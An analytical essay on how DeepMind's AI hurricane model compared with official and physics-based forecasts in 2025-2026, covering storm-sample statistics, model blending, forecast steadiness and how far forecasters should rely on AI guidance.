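A single storm can also change a season's averages. In 2025 the GFS had its worst hurricane season in more than two decades, and Hurricane Melissa alone raised its average Atlantic track errors by roughly 20% to 30% in forecasts four to seven days ahead. The GFS would have had a poor year without Melissa, but the size of its long-range deficit depends heavily on that storm.

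The number of storms is a more realistic measure of the evidence than the number of forecasts. Suppose two versions of a model are equally good, and forecasters compare them on 11 storms, about as many as the 2025 comparison covered. A given version would do better on at least eight of the 11 by luck about 11% of the time, and on at least nine about 3% of the time. One Atlantic season can therefore reveal a large and consistent advantage, but not a small one. If Google updates its model every few months, there may be too few storms to judge any version on its own record.

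The evidence for DeepMind's lead on storm tracks is stronger than this. Its track forecasts beat the official forecast at two and three days in both oceans in 2025, and led again in 2026 under very different conditions. Its lead at five days is less certain because it depends mostly on Pacific storms.

Isaias is one more success, but a single success or failure is weak evidence. The Center does not judge a model by one storm, and Hogsett notes that traditional models did better on some storms in 2025.

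### Why the official forecast trailed

The Center's forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions but still had larger track errors than the model, for several reasons. Early in the 2025 season, they had little evidence that the model deserved more weight than others. Cangialosi and colleagues add that some AI models' forecasts did not consistently arrive in time for routine use. Blending DeepMind's predictions with those of less accurate models also moved the official track away from the best prediction.

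Another reason is that forecasters deliberately avoid large changes from one forecast to the next, because officials may be ordering evacuations and a track that swings back and forth is hard to act on. Suppose the models shift by 100 miles, and forecasters close half of the remaining gap every six hours. If the shift is real, the official track is 50 miles behind at first and about 12 miles behind after 12 hours. If the models swing back six hours later, the public has seen a shift of 50 miles instead of 100. Lowry says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness.

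For Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had substantially lower track errors than the Center and every other model. But its forecasts initially shifted far more from one to the next than the Center's did.

### How closely to follow the best model

The 2025 figures are a good reason to give DeepMind more weight in track forecasts. A point halfway between two predicted positions can't be farther from the storm than the average of their two errors. At 48 hours, HCCA's average error was 52.5 nautical miles and DeepMind's was 41.4, so a half-and-half blend would have had an average error of at most 47.0, compared with 49.2 for the official forecast. At 72 hours, the blend's error would have been at most 77.0, compared with 81.4. The blend would have had a lower average error than the official forecast at every lead time from 12 to 72 hours.

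During Melissa, forecasters often described their track as a blend of these two models. If they had used an equal blend all season, they would have done better on average. This is partly hindsight, since nobody knew in June which new model would be best, but by 2026 they had a season of evidence. A blend would also be steadier than DeepMind's track alone, because if DeepMind's track jumps by 100 miles and HCCA's doesn't move, an equal blend moves by only 50.

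The figures do not support the same change for intensity forecasts. An equal blend of DeepMind and HCCA might not have beaten the official forecast at 48 or 72 hours in the Atlantic, and the forecasters were already more accurate than DeepMind in the eastern Pacific.

A model that learns from history has few examples of the most dangerous storms, which is one reason for caution. DeepMind did very well on Melissa, but that is only one extreme case. Unusual combinations of storms are another reason. In September 2025, Humberto and Imelda came close enough to affect each other, and long-range models predicted different paths for Imelda. The official track errors for Imelda were much larger than usual. The Center responded by sending aircraft around both systems on the same flight to collect more data for the models. A forecaster who merely copied one model would have had no reason to request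 that data.

Forecasters also can't see why DeepMind makes a particular prediction. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". Franklin made a similar point in WUSF's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). Forecasters understand the physics behind the GFS, but it was still among the least accurate track models of 2025, so an explanation doesn't guarantee accuracy. Explanations would be most useful for recognizing when a normally reliable model is about to fail.

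Until researchers can provide them, other kinds of models are the best available check. Physics-based and AI models tend to make different errors, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement among DeepMind's 50 forecasts, which share the same training and could all be wrong in the same way. The forecast that Melissa would reach Category 5 became more credible when regional models also predicted it.

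A sensible default would be to start each track forecast from an equal blend of DeepMind and HCCA and depart from it only for a stated reason, such as an unusual interaction between storms or an aircraft measurement that contradicts the model's starting point. For intensity, forecasters should keep the broader mix that has worked well.

### Why adjustment is easier than in a hospital

A hurricane forecaster learns the outcome of a one-day forecast the next day and of a five-day forecast five days later, whereas a 28-day mortality score takes four weeks to check. The forecasts for Melissa were being tested while the storm was still approaching Jamaica.

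The outcome is also easier to interpret than in medicine, where a doctor's response to a risk score can change the outcome the score predicted. A forecaster's warning can save lives but cannot change the storm, so relying more heavily on a model doesn't distort its record.

The Center also publishes the errors of competing models on the same forecasts, broken down by ocean, task and lead time. A forecaster who doubts DeepMind's model for a particular ocean, task or lead time can turn to HCCA or a regional model whose recent errors she already knows. Few hospitals run several competing tools on the same patients, so a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert usually has only her own judgement to rely on.

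The users are specialists who have spent years learning the strengths and weaknesses of models, and they explain their choices in writing every six hours. They also take part in the scoring. Papin, who held back from forecasting Category 5 on October 25, co-wrote the report that measured the season's errors. The Center also gives Google regular feedback, so its forecasters can ask for faults to be fixed instead of only working around them.

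Rapid feedback still does not protect forecasters against the first failure of a model that has done well for two seasons, and the chatbot experiments suggest that such feedback can even make people more likely to follow that first error. Before the 2027 season, the Center could decide when to give DeepMind's model less weight, such as after large track errors on three storms in a row or when a new version has not yet been tested on recent hurricanes.
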